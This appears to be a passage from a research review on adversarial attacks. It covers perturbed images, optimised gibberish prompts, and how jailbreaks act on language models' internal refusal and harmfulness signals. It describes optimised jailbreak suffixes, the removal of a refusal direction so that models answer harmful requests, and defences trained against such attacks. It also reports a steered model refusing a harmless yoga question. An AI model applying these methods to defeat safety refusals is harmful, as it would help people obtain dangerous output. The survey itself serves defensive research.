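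Writing on a picture and editing it through a generator both limit the attacker to visible, mostly nameable content. Their success shows that an attack can work through concepts, but not how small perturbations work. PGD, which isn't limited to such content, makes whichever changes to the pixels raise the target's score fastest, and these may have little to do with the neurons that respond to the written word. One could test this by perturbing a photograph slightly towards "iPod", holding those neurons at their original values, and checking whether the attack still works.

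### Attacked images at a glance

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made the task hard enough for a slight influence to show, because people normally ignore small perturbations. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

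The team designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, and in front of each network they put a filter that blurred the image as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, which is visible on a screen but does not make a cat look like a dog to someone with time to look. As a control, they flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept the amount and texture of the noise but destroyed its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbation almost never fooled a network.

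People made more mistakes with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but borderline for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

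Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations cause mistakes only by hiding parts of the object, such as a cat's ears. They included trials in which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" with only "cat" and "dog" on offer. People chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups of images. Hiding part of an aeroplane would give them no reason to prefer "dog", so the perturbations must have carried some information about the target that human vision can use.

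Elsayed and colleagues did not ask people what that information was, but they examined the images themselves and noticed broken or sharpened edges and altered textures. People can describe these features, but they are not concepts such as "dog".

### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess, with no time limit, how a machine had labelled each picture. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to get a confident answer from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and most were not slightly altered photographs. An orange-yellow blob, for instance, was labelled a bagel.

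Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance, which was 98% when people chose between AlexNet's label and a random one. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object that this measure counts agreeing with the network on 2 of 48 pictures the same as agreeing on all 48. In the version with 48 labels, about 90% of people agreed with the network by this measure, but 45% of people guessing at random would have too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead.

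| Images | Options | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in a corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
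| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People agreed with the network more often than chance in every row. But choosing correctly between two labels is much easier than recognising what is in a picture. Suppose a person can see only that a pattern is round and yellowish, and that this description fits 20 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the network's choice, "bagel". A random alternative will also fit only about 2% of the time, so the person will pick "bagel" about 99% of the time. Given all 1,000 labels, the same person will have to guess among the 20 that fit, and will be right 5% of the time. Without a list, the person might not think of "bagel" at all.

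Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably could not identify most of the targets without some idea of the options. They compare the images to a cloud that resembles a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier's output cannot show that difference, because the classifier has to assign a label.

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people were relying on such general properties. They showed people ten of the abstract patterns, with four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the wrong labels shared some obvious property with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, AlexNet labelled one glowing orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network was more than 99% confident even with all its other labels available.

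The experimenters chose the competing labels by eye, and if those labels suited a picture better than the network's own, people would agree with the network less often. In another of their experiments, with pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement fell below chance, which suggests that this happened. Their results with static do not have this problem. They generated new static images for AlexNet and a ResNet-18 and asked people which of three images matched a given class. Agreement was at chance, and no image did significantly better.

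The two teams were arguing about whether people and networks recognise objects in similar ways. Whether people can name what is in the images is a narrower question, and the orange curve is a fairly clear case. Anyone can see that it is orange and curved, and those properties presumably help the network too, but people cannot see why it should be a volcano rather than a table lamp. Some of the new static images seem to contain nothing people can name.

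Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the well-known picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an invisible change. They attribute this to the limits of eyesight and screens rather than to a difference in concepts. Elsayed and colleagues write that people see no meaningful structure in the change even when it is magnified, so eyesight cannot be the whole explanation.

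### Small perturbations with unlimited time

The later experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues are the most relevant to ordinary attacks, because the perturbations were between 2/255 and 16/255 and people could look for as long as they liked. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. In one, they saw two versions of the same photograph, such as a picture of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat. In other blocks of trials, they were asked about trucks instead, so they could not score above chance by always choosing the more distorted picture.

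At a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If every choice was either a detection or a guess, people detected the difference in 4% of trials and the network in 71%. Averaged over all four sizes, people chose the favoured version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

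The effect is reliable but tiny, and picking the more cat-like omelette 52% of the time does not mean recognising a cat in it. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle statistical regularities of natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. Edges may be among these regularities. Perturbations made with transformer networks followed the edges in the photograph more closely than those made with convolutional networks, and people more often judged the resulting images to resemble the target. But edge strength explains only a little of people's preferences, with a correlation of 0.16 across individual pairs.

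As in the earlier study, the perturbations had to fool several networks at once. This filters out flaws specific to any one network and may also make the perturbations more meaningful. When Elsayed and colleagues used fewer networks to perturb an image of a cat towards "dog", the result looked much less like a dog. A typical attack on one network might therefore influence people even less.

### Artefacts that carry information

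*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that a pattern in an adversarial image may be an artefact of how the network processes the image. The debate often assumes only two options, that the pattern is a real property of the class or that it is random noise. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact in Buckner's sense. It reliably shows where the light source is, but its rings and streaks come from the lens as much as from the scene.

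Buckner also gives the example of one of his cycling routes in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering shape in the field of vision. He had no visual migraines anywhere else in the country, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest. Non-robust features could likewise predict "plane" because pictures of planes have a characteristic effect on a network's layers, and not because the features are properties of planes.

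A feature that people cannot recognise is not necessarily an artefact, however. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Buckner therefore suggests other tests. One is to look for the same feature with very different methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear with the others. Another is to intervene, as when medication stops the aura but leaves the trees unchanged, which shows that the aura is not part of the forest.

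Evidence from comparing different methods is mixed. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained by other methods, as we would expect if those features were artefacts. But people respond slightly to some perturbations, even though human vision differs from an image classifier far more than two training methods differ from each other. So at least part of what those perturbations contain is probably present in the photographs, not just in the networks.

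People can also name an artefact once they understand where it comes from. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these patterns to the way the networks enlarge an image, and could then recognise and reduce them. If some non-robust features turn out to be artefacts, people may learn to identify them in the same way. Their names would then refer to the network's processing rather than to parts of the pictured object, such as wings or fur.

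### Perturbations against adversarially trained networks

The same attack can produce much more recognisable changes against a network that has had adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that large perturbations against such networks gave the pictures visible characteristics of another class, whereas perturbations against ordinary networks looked like noise.

Their toy problem helps explain the difference. Slight shifts to the 400 weak cues no longer work against an adversarially trained classifier, because it relies on the one strong cue. To change its answer, the attacker has to move that cue, the best single piece of evidence about the class, from 1 or −1 past zero, which would mean drawing wings if the cue were "has wings".

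Something similar should happen with photographs. Features such as outlines and large areas of texture survive adversarial training, and an attacker can change these only with large, coordinated changes to many pixels. People use many of the same features, so they can recognise something in the changes. Other restrictions on the attacker have a similar effect. Elsayed and colleagues mention a picture of a cat that other researchers altered so that a network would label it a computer even after it was rotated or rescaled. The changes added parts that look like a computer.

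Features of this kind also seem to be more widely shared between networks. Springer and colleagues made targeted attacks on one network and tried them on others with different architectures. Attacks made on an ordinary network mostly failed to produce the intended label, but attacks made on a network with a small amount of adversarial training, against perturbations of size 1/16, succeeded far more often.

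Whether people can recognise a perturbation therefore depends heavily on the network under attack. Raising the contrast reveals the target class in perturbations against adversarially trained networks, but not in those against ordinary networks. This makes it less likely that perturbations against ordinary networks are pictures of the target class too faint to see. The comparison is fair only when both kinds of perturbation are shown at the same contrast, because attacks on adversarially trained networks usually need larger changes. Ordinary networks may still respond to small fragments of familiar patterns, since thousands of scattered fragments could look like noise.

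Even a robust network's representation of a class only partly matches a human's. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, people agreed with each other about ambiguous images more often than robust models agreed with people. An attacker who changes an image to make such a network more likely to label it "lion" may end up drawing a mane, but may also exploit some other stable pattern that only the network associates with lions.

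## Unreadable text that language models can use

A string of text can look like gibberish and still reliably change a language model's response. The string is visible to anyone who reads the prompt, whereas changes to a photograph can be too faint to notice. The question of why such strings work arose largely from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes prompt suffixes that an automated search optimised on two open models, Vicuna 7B and 13B. The suffixes also got ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to answer requests they normally refuse, although they rarely worked on Claude 2.

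There are simpler explanations for this transfer than a language that models share and people cannot read. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so an attack on one could be expected to work on the other. Meade, Patel and Reddy later found inconsistent transfer between 13 open models (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, 2024). Part of one suffix also read like a clumsy instruction about the form of the answer, rather than gibberish.

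### Turning sentences into gibberish

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether gibberish can carry meaning by making it from sentences whose meaning they knew. They scored each candidate string $x$ by how likely models were to turn it back into the original sentence $S$:

$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

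Here $M$ is either Mistral 7B or Vicuna 7B, and $t$ is a request such as "translate the string into natural language". The search started from the sentence's words in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. It then replaced one token at a time with tokens that improved the score.

One of the sentences was "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". The result looks like a mix of several languages and broken computer code, but it still contains "EcoGardens", "launched", "initiative", and the separate pieces "sust" and "able". It also includes "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", German for packaging material. Other additions, such as "grammar" and "Parse", may be hints about the translation task.

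### Questions about invented facts and simple sums

Duan and colleagues then gave models the unreadable text followed by a question in plain English. The first test used 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so models could not answer from memory. A typical question was which company had launched the initiative, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected keyword. The second test used 100 easy word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, which require more than copying a word from the text.

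The control was the shuffled words with exclamation marks that the search started from. The table gives average accuracy for the two models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

| Test | Models | Natural text | Shuffled control | Unreadable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
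| Arithmetic | Used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | Others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The control contains every word of the original in shuffled order, yet models did much better with the gibberish. The search must therefore have added something the shuffled words lack, probably information about how the words belong together. In one problem, Carly collects seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with fourteen. Someone who has only the shuffled words cannot tell which animals have five arms, so the total could be 49 or 103. The search favours strings that let models recover the right version, but the results do not show whether models use the order of the surviving words or the added fragments.

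The arithmetic scores are the better measure of understanding. A statement about an invented company usually contains only one company name, so a model can answer some of the questions by repeating that name. This helps explain why even the control reached 54%.

Duan and colleagues also tried to rule out keyword spotting in the arithmetic test. They kept the 70% of tokens in each original problem that most influenced the model and mixed in random tokens. Four models scored between 16% and 28% on this text, compared with 41% to 75% on the gibberish. But in the example they give, the deleted tokens include the number of arms on the seastar (14), which is needed to solve the problem. The comparison therefore makes the gibberish look better than it should.

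The strings do not appear to be a private code shared by Mistral and Vicuna, because those two models did not consistently perform better on them than other models did. On invented facts, Mistral and Vicuna kept 97% of their accuracy on natural text, while the other models kept 82%. On arithmetic, they kept only 42%, while the others kept 62%. Models can also use the strings without being trained as chatbots. Versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B without that training solved 38% and 42% of the unreadable problems after seeing eight examples in ordinary language.

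### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also trained models on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They shortened the instructions, replaced them with unreadable equivalents and left the answers in plain English. They compared each model with one trained on the readable instructions, using GPT-4o to choose the better response to new requests. The models trained on unreadable instructions won 49.8% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B, so the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

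However, a model could learn a lot from the answers alone. To measure this, the team trained more models, some with random tokens as instructions and some with no instructions, and tested every version on questions with known answers.

| Instructions in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unreadable | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
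| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Llama 3 70B did clearly better with the unreadable instructions than with no instructions. For Gemma, the difference was only 2.3 percentage points, so most of what it learned must have come from the answers.

Training can also make models better at reading such text. Four models solved an average of 31.8% of new unreadable mathematics problems after training on unreadable ones, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones. The models might have learned patterns peculiar to the gibberish, or just become better at ignoring noise.

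### Reading through the noise

Duan and colleagues deleted each token of the gibberish in turn to see which ones matter, measuring how much Llama 3 8B's final activations changed. Deleting tokens from the original problem usually had more effect than deleting the added ones. They conclude that models filter out the noise and reconstruct the meaning from the original words that remain.

The evidence for the rebuilding is weaker. As the model read the plain-English question that followed, its activations became more like those for the readable version of the problem. Some of this increase in similarity would happen anyway, because both inputs end with the same question. The team also translated activations from the middle of the network into words and found some keywords in a more natural order, but showed this for only a few examples.

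Language models can read damaged text that no search has optimised for them. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within every word of news sentences, and GPT-4 removed 95% of the errors when it restored them. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama models' activations for scrambled words with those for the correct spellings. The activations had nothing in common at first but grew more similar from layer to layer, and they ended up nearly identical when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled. Hiding the rest of the sentence made little difference, so the models were working mainly from the letters.

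Duan and colleagues' result may therefore be an extreme case of the same skill. They acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain some of the original words. When they started the search without those words and barred it from using them, the results were much worse. We would expect this if most of the meaning lies in the surviving words, although a better search might still find strings that work without them.

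### Comparison with the relabelled images

The paper's title echoes that of Ilyas and colleagues, and its training experiment resembles theirs, in which networks learned to classify photographs from apparently mislabelled pictures. But in the fixed-target version of that experiment, a network that relied on what people could see in the pictures would learn the wrong answers, so it could succeed only by using the perturbations. The unreadable text still contains recognisable words that help a model reach the right answer, as if the altered pictures of dogs had kept the label "dog".

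A closer equivalent would use strings from which models reconstruct a different fact than the readable words describe. For example, the readable words might be about a packaging initiative, but models would answer questions as if the text reported a fall in profits. That would be strong evidence that models use a vocabulary people do not share.

Duan and colleagues did not test whether people can answer the questions either. Most English speakers could probably find the company's name in the EcoGardens string, and someone who also knew a little French and German could recover most of the sentence. The text looks unreadable at first glance, but a patient reader might understand much more of it.

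### What gibberish prompts are made of

In the earlier *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) studied gibberish that did not start from a sentence. They searched for 20-token prompts that would make a model output a chosen text, such as the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article. When the target was a Wikipedia sentence, they succeeded in 66% of cases with Vicuna 7B and 40% with Llama 2 7B.

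On average, only about two of the 20 tokens came from the chosen text, and prompts with more of them were not significantly more successful. Other tokens were related to the text less directly, such as "wiki", which often appeared in prompts for Wikipedia sentences but never in the sentences themselves. Cherepanova and Zou also measured how hard each token is to predict from the one before it. Random strings scored 13.35, the gibberish 13.08 and natural prompts 12.06, so the gibberish had some structure but was much closer to random text than to natural prompts.

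The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of them from working, and deleting all the punctuation from the Llama 2 prompts stopped 97%. This doesn't show that punctuation has a special role, because changing any two or more tokens stopped over 90%. The test was also strict, requiring the model to output the whole text exactly, so garbled text that only has to convey a general meaning could still work after more changes.

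Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied what each token does in similar prompts. In ten-token prompts for the model Pythia 6.9B, they could delete roughly a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. Some of the other tokens were fillers, which they could not remove but could replace with many unrelated tokens. Keywords had few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token mattered most and often led naturally into the output.

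Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in an easily understood way. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Natural text behaved much like the gibberish in these tests. The team could delete an average of 61% of the tokens from ordinary Wikipedia passages without changing how the model continued them. They conclude that gibberish prompts work because of how models process language in general.

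Readable words also seem to help the search. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for garbled prompts that produce the same responses as ordinary ones. They also had GPT-4 guess each original prompt from the responses. Searches that started from GPT-4's guess produced a prompt that matched the original's effect better than the guess in 92% of cases, compared with only 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. The garbled version of a request for two ways to aerate soil still contains the words "aerate soil". This may be one reason the prompts transferred well between models. On 13 of 14 models, more than half of the responses got the top rating for answering the original request.

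Some evidence suggests that models process gibberish differently from ordinary text. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that machine-generated prompts activate qualitatively different units from human-written ones, at every level of the network. That makes it unlikely that models translate gibberish into normal language in the first few layers and then process both alike. Some of the difference could come from units that respond to computer code or foreign words, which would not be a private vocabulary.

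Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, placed gibberish before multiple-choice science questions. With the best such prompt, Qwen3.5-27B answered 55.2% correctly, compared with 41.1% for the best of several standard prompts. Gibberish was less effective at steering the model to the first option, which it chose 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% with a readable prompt on an unrelated subject. The researchers conclude that steering a model towards a very specific output requires coherent language. But Cherepanova and Zou had already used gibberish to make models produce exact sentences, so the weaker steering may be due to a less powerful search for prompts. The prompts in *Spurious Prompts* also kept a little plain English about the format of the answer, which makes it hard to attribute the gain in accuracy to the gibberish.

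These findings do not carry over directly to jailbreaks. Duan and colleagues selected strings that preserve a known sentence, whereas a search for a jailbreak suffix rewards only the model's response, so the suffix need not correspond to any sentence. It can still have an effect that people can describe. In *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues found that some suffixes give a model's answers an ordinary trait, such as a particular format. In a harmless example from *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a single suffix made Llama 3.2 3B answer 29 of 30 new prompts in German. A similar suffix for Gemma 2 2B worked on 73% of new prompts, but on only 5% when used with the larger Gemma 2 9B. However, a suffix could make a model answer in German just by containing a few German words.

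## Jailbreaks and the internal signals for harmfulness and refusal

A chat model refuses some requests and answers others, so its activations must differ between the two cases before it writes its first word. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that captures much of this difference and controls whether the model refuses. They can therefore check whether a jailbreak works because it shifts the activations along this direction, even when the prompt makes no sense to a reader.

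### Computing and testing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's request. For a given layer and token, they subtracted one average from the other:

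$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activations on instruction $x$. The formula gives one candidate direction per layer and token. The team kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

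They then tested the direction by adding it to the activations or removing it:

$$h' = h + r \qquad\qquad h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$$

The vector $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, so $\hat r^\top h$ is the reading along the direction. If this reading averages 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, adding $r$ raises the reading on a typical harmless request from 1 to 5, while removing the direction sets the reading to 0 on every request.

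Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely affected most other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on a broad knowledge test before the removal and 79.8% after it.

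But Llama 2 7B seems to have another way of withholding harmful answers that doesn't depend on this direction. With the direction removed, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default one.

Researchers still use the recipe, sometimes with a different comparison. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average for requests the model did not refuse from the average for those it did. Among plainly worded requests, the harmful ones and the refused ones are nearly the same set, so a direction computed from either comparison could track the harm in the request, the coming refusal, or both. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that the direction might represent something like "danger"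 or have no simple meaning.

### One optimised suffix on a small model

To see how an attack affects this direction, Arditi and colleagues found one optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests, each with no suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the request had no suffix or a random one. With the optimised suffix, their component along that direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

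The team traced the drop to attention heads, the parts of each layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head computes how much to take from each earlier token. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally took their information from the harmful request. When the optimised suffix was added, they took much more from it, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

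The team tested only one suffix on one small model. They observed the drop but did not reverse it, so it could have accompanied the jailbreak without being necessary for it.

### Restoring the signal under four kinds of attack

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with optimised suffixes, rewordings by another language model, prompts from a genetic search, and templates written by people. For each type of attack, they averaged the change in activations between the original requests and the attacked versions that succeeded. In all three models, this change pointed partly against the refusal direction, much more than it would have by chance.

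The match was far from complete. In Llama and Mistral, the cosine similarity stayed below about 0.6 at every layer, so most of the change lay in other directions. These might reflect, for example, the topic of a role-play scene or the style of the prompt.

The team then kept the attacked prompts unchanged but reset the reading along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests. This disabled nearly all the attacks without making the models' writing worse. The attacks therefore needed to lower this reading, whatever else they changed. But the test does not establish what the reading means, because raising it also makes models refuse questions about yoga.

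#### Training without the signal

If attacks succeed by lowering one signal, a model that learns to refuse without that signal should be harder to attack. Yu and colleagues trained the models to refuse harmful requests while randomly removing the refusal direction from their activations. Because training changes the model, they recomputed the direction every four steps. As a control, they trained other copies on the same data without removing the direction.

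Each table cell gives the attack success rates for the original model, the control and the model trained without the signal. In the last row, the researchers attacked the activations directly by setting the reading to its average for harmless requests.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3% | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6% | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6% |
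| Rewording by a model | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5% | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8% | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8% |
| Genetic search | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9% | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5% | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5% |
| Human-written templates | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5% | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5% | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9% |
| Direct change to activations | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4% | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1% | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8% |

Training the models to refuse without the signal clearly helped, and it did not make them much more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound alarming. But this improvement is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than the restoration test, because a rival method that never uses the refusal direction also worked. It perturbs the numbers that represent the input tokens, and it reduced the success of optimised suffixes on Llama to 11.8%. Any training against well-chosen perturbations might work about as well on such attacks.

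Some optimised suffixes still worked on the retrained Llama by pushing it into another language or into slang. One partly readable suffix contained the word "italiano", and the model apologised and complied in Italian. Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, which may explain why the training did not cover such cases.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

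Chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the tokens that normally follow the request are missing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took this as a sign that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the request. They compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.

With plainly worded requests, the harmfulness and refusal signals can be told apart only when the model makes a mistake. The team collected harmful requests that a model had answered without any jailbreak, and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations on the answered harmful requests resembled those on other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those on harmless requests that the model had answered. The harmless requests it had refused showed the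 opposite pattern. So the earlier position reflects whether the request is harmful, and the later one reflects what the model is about to do.

The team computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two had different meanings.

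Zhao and colleagues therefore described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. This reverses the usual link between harm and saying no, because the correct answer for a harmful request is "Certainly".

| What the user wants | Change to the activations | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | Add harmfulness | No | Certainly |
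| To make a cake | Add refusal | No | No |
| To make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness | Certainly | No |
| To make a bomb | Add refusal | Certainly | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model say "sorry" in an ordinary conversation but "Certainly" here, so the direction can't simply promote words of refusal. Adding the refusal direction makes the model deny that a bomb could cause harm, whereas a signal for danger should make it acknowledge the harm.

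That result also raises doubt about whether "refusal" is the right name for the direction. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not refusing, which would mean declining to answer the question. The researchers agreed that the direction may work more shallowly, by directly promoting words the model has learned to use when it refuses. They added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", steering produces a mixture of refusals and negative answers.

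When Zhao and colleagues examined jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. They describe this as a model that believes a request is harmful and complies anyway. They measured whether the activations resemble those on known harmful requests, which is less than a belief but still useful. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal identified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

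The harmfulness signal also remained after further training that taught a model to accept harmful requests. The finding on optimised suffixes is also consistent with this, because a suffix could lower the refusal signal at the end of the prompt without hiding the harm in the request. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work by Zou and others, which found that such suffixes left representations of harmfulness largely unchanged.

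### Different attacks suppress different signals

Not every jailbreak leaves the harmfulness signal in place. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B under three kinds of successful attack. They measured at the end of the prompt and during the answer, recomputing both directions for the answer. The table shows the results for a late layer of Llama.

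| Kind of attack | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording by another model | Low | High | High |
| Hiding the request in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

In Llama's middle layers, around layer 12, the directions for harmfulness and refusal largely coincide. By layer 27 they are nearly perpendicular, so an attack could lower one signal without lowering the other.

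The row for rewording is hard to reconcile with the idea that all jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, because the refusal signal was active before the answer and the model still complied. But in experiments by Yu and colleagues, the same rewording method lowered what they call the refusal feature, and resetting that feature stopped the attack.

This might be because the teams took their readings at different positions. Yu and colleagues used the last token of the user's turn and described the feature as a predictor of harmfulness. If that token belongs to the request itself, their feature may be closer to what Zhao and colleagues call harmfulness. Rewording would then lower the same signal in both studies, though the teams gave it different names. The teams also tested different models, so this is a guess.

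Rewording can make a request vaguer or add an innocent purpose, and the new wording may really be less clearly harmful than the original. A low harmfulness reading is therefore not always an error by the model.

Chua and colleagues interpret the high readings during the answer as the model recognizing harm too late to stop. A simpler possibility is that the activations reflect the harmful text the model has just written, whether or not the model recognizes it as harmful. The refusal signal was also high while the model was complying, so a high reading does not mean the model is refusing. The team also plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible.

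#### Linking the two signals

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that harmful requests would activate both directions together. The models should then refuse a harmful request unless the attack suppresses both signals. On Llama, the success rate of rewording attacks fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, and that of persuasion attacks fell from 65.5% to 1.0%. The rate for attacks that hid the request in code fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%.

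This is the predicted pattern, but ordinary training on the same examples produced much of it too. Ordinary training reduced the success rate of rewording attacks to 4.7% and of persuasion attacks to 3.7%, but did nothing to stop code attacks, which succeeded 45.5% of the time. The clearest benefit of linking the signals was fewer mistaken refusals, with the linked model refusing 3.5% of harmless questions on one test, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, linking the signals also reduced the success rate of code attacks from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the signals in that model may not vanish as completely. The study did not include optimised suffixes.

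### More than one direction for refusal

Other researchers have challenged the idea that refusal has a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search to find cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every positively weighted sum of a few basic directions. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are basic directions, then $r_1 + r_2$ and $3r_1 + r_2$ also belong to the cone, and each can control refusal. The difference between two averages gives only one vector, so it cannot reveal a cone.

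Wollschläger and colleagues also found that geometry alone does not show whether two directions belong to separate mechanisms. Even if the directions are perpendicular in one layer, later layers may combine them, so changing one alters the effect of the other. The test with "Certainly" and "No" compared the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, so it is more informative than the similarity of 0.1 between them.

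*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this was because all the kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while features specific to each kind shaped the style of the reply.

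A shared core would explain why one averaged direction controls refusal so well even though refusal has more than one part. Any single vector only roughly summarizes those parts, so an attack could change some of them without changing the average much.

### Attention heads that attacks weaken or strengthen

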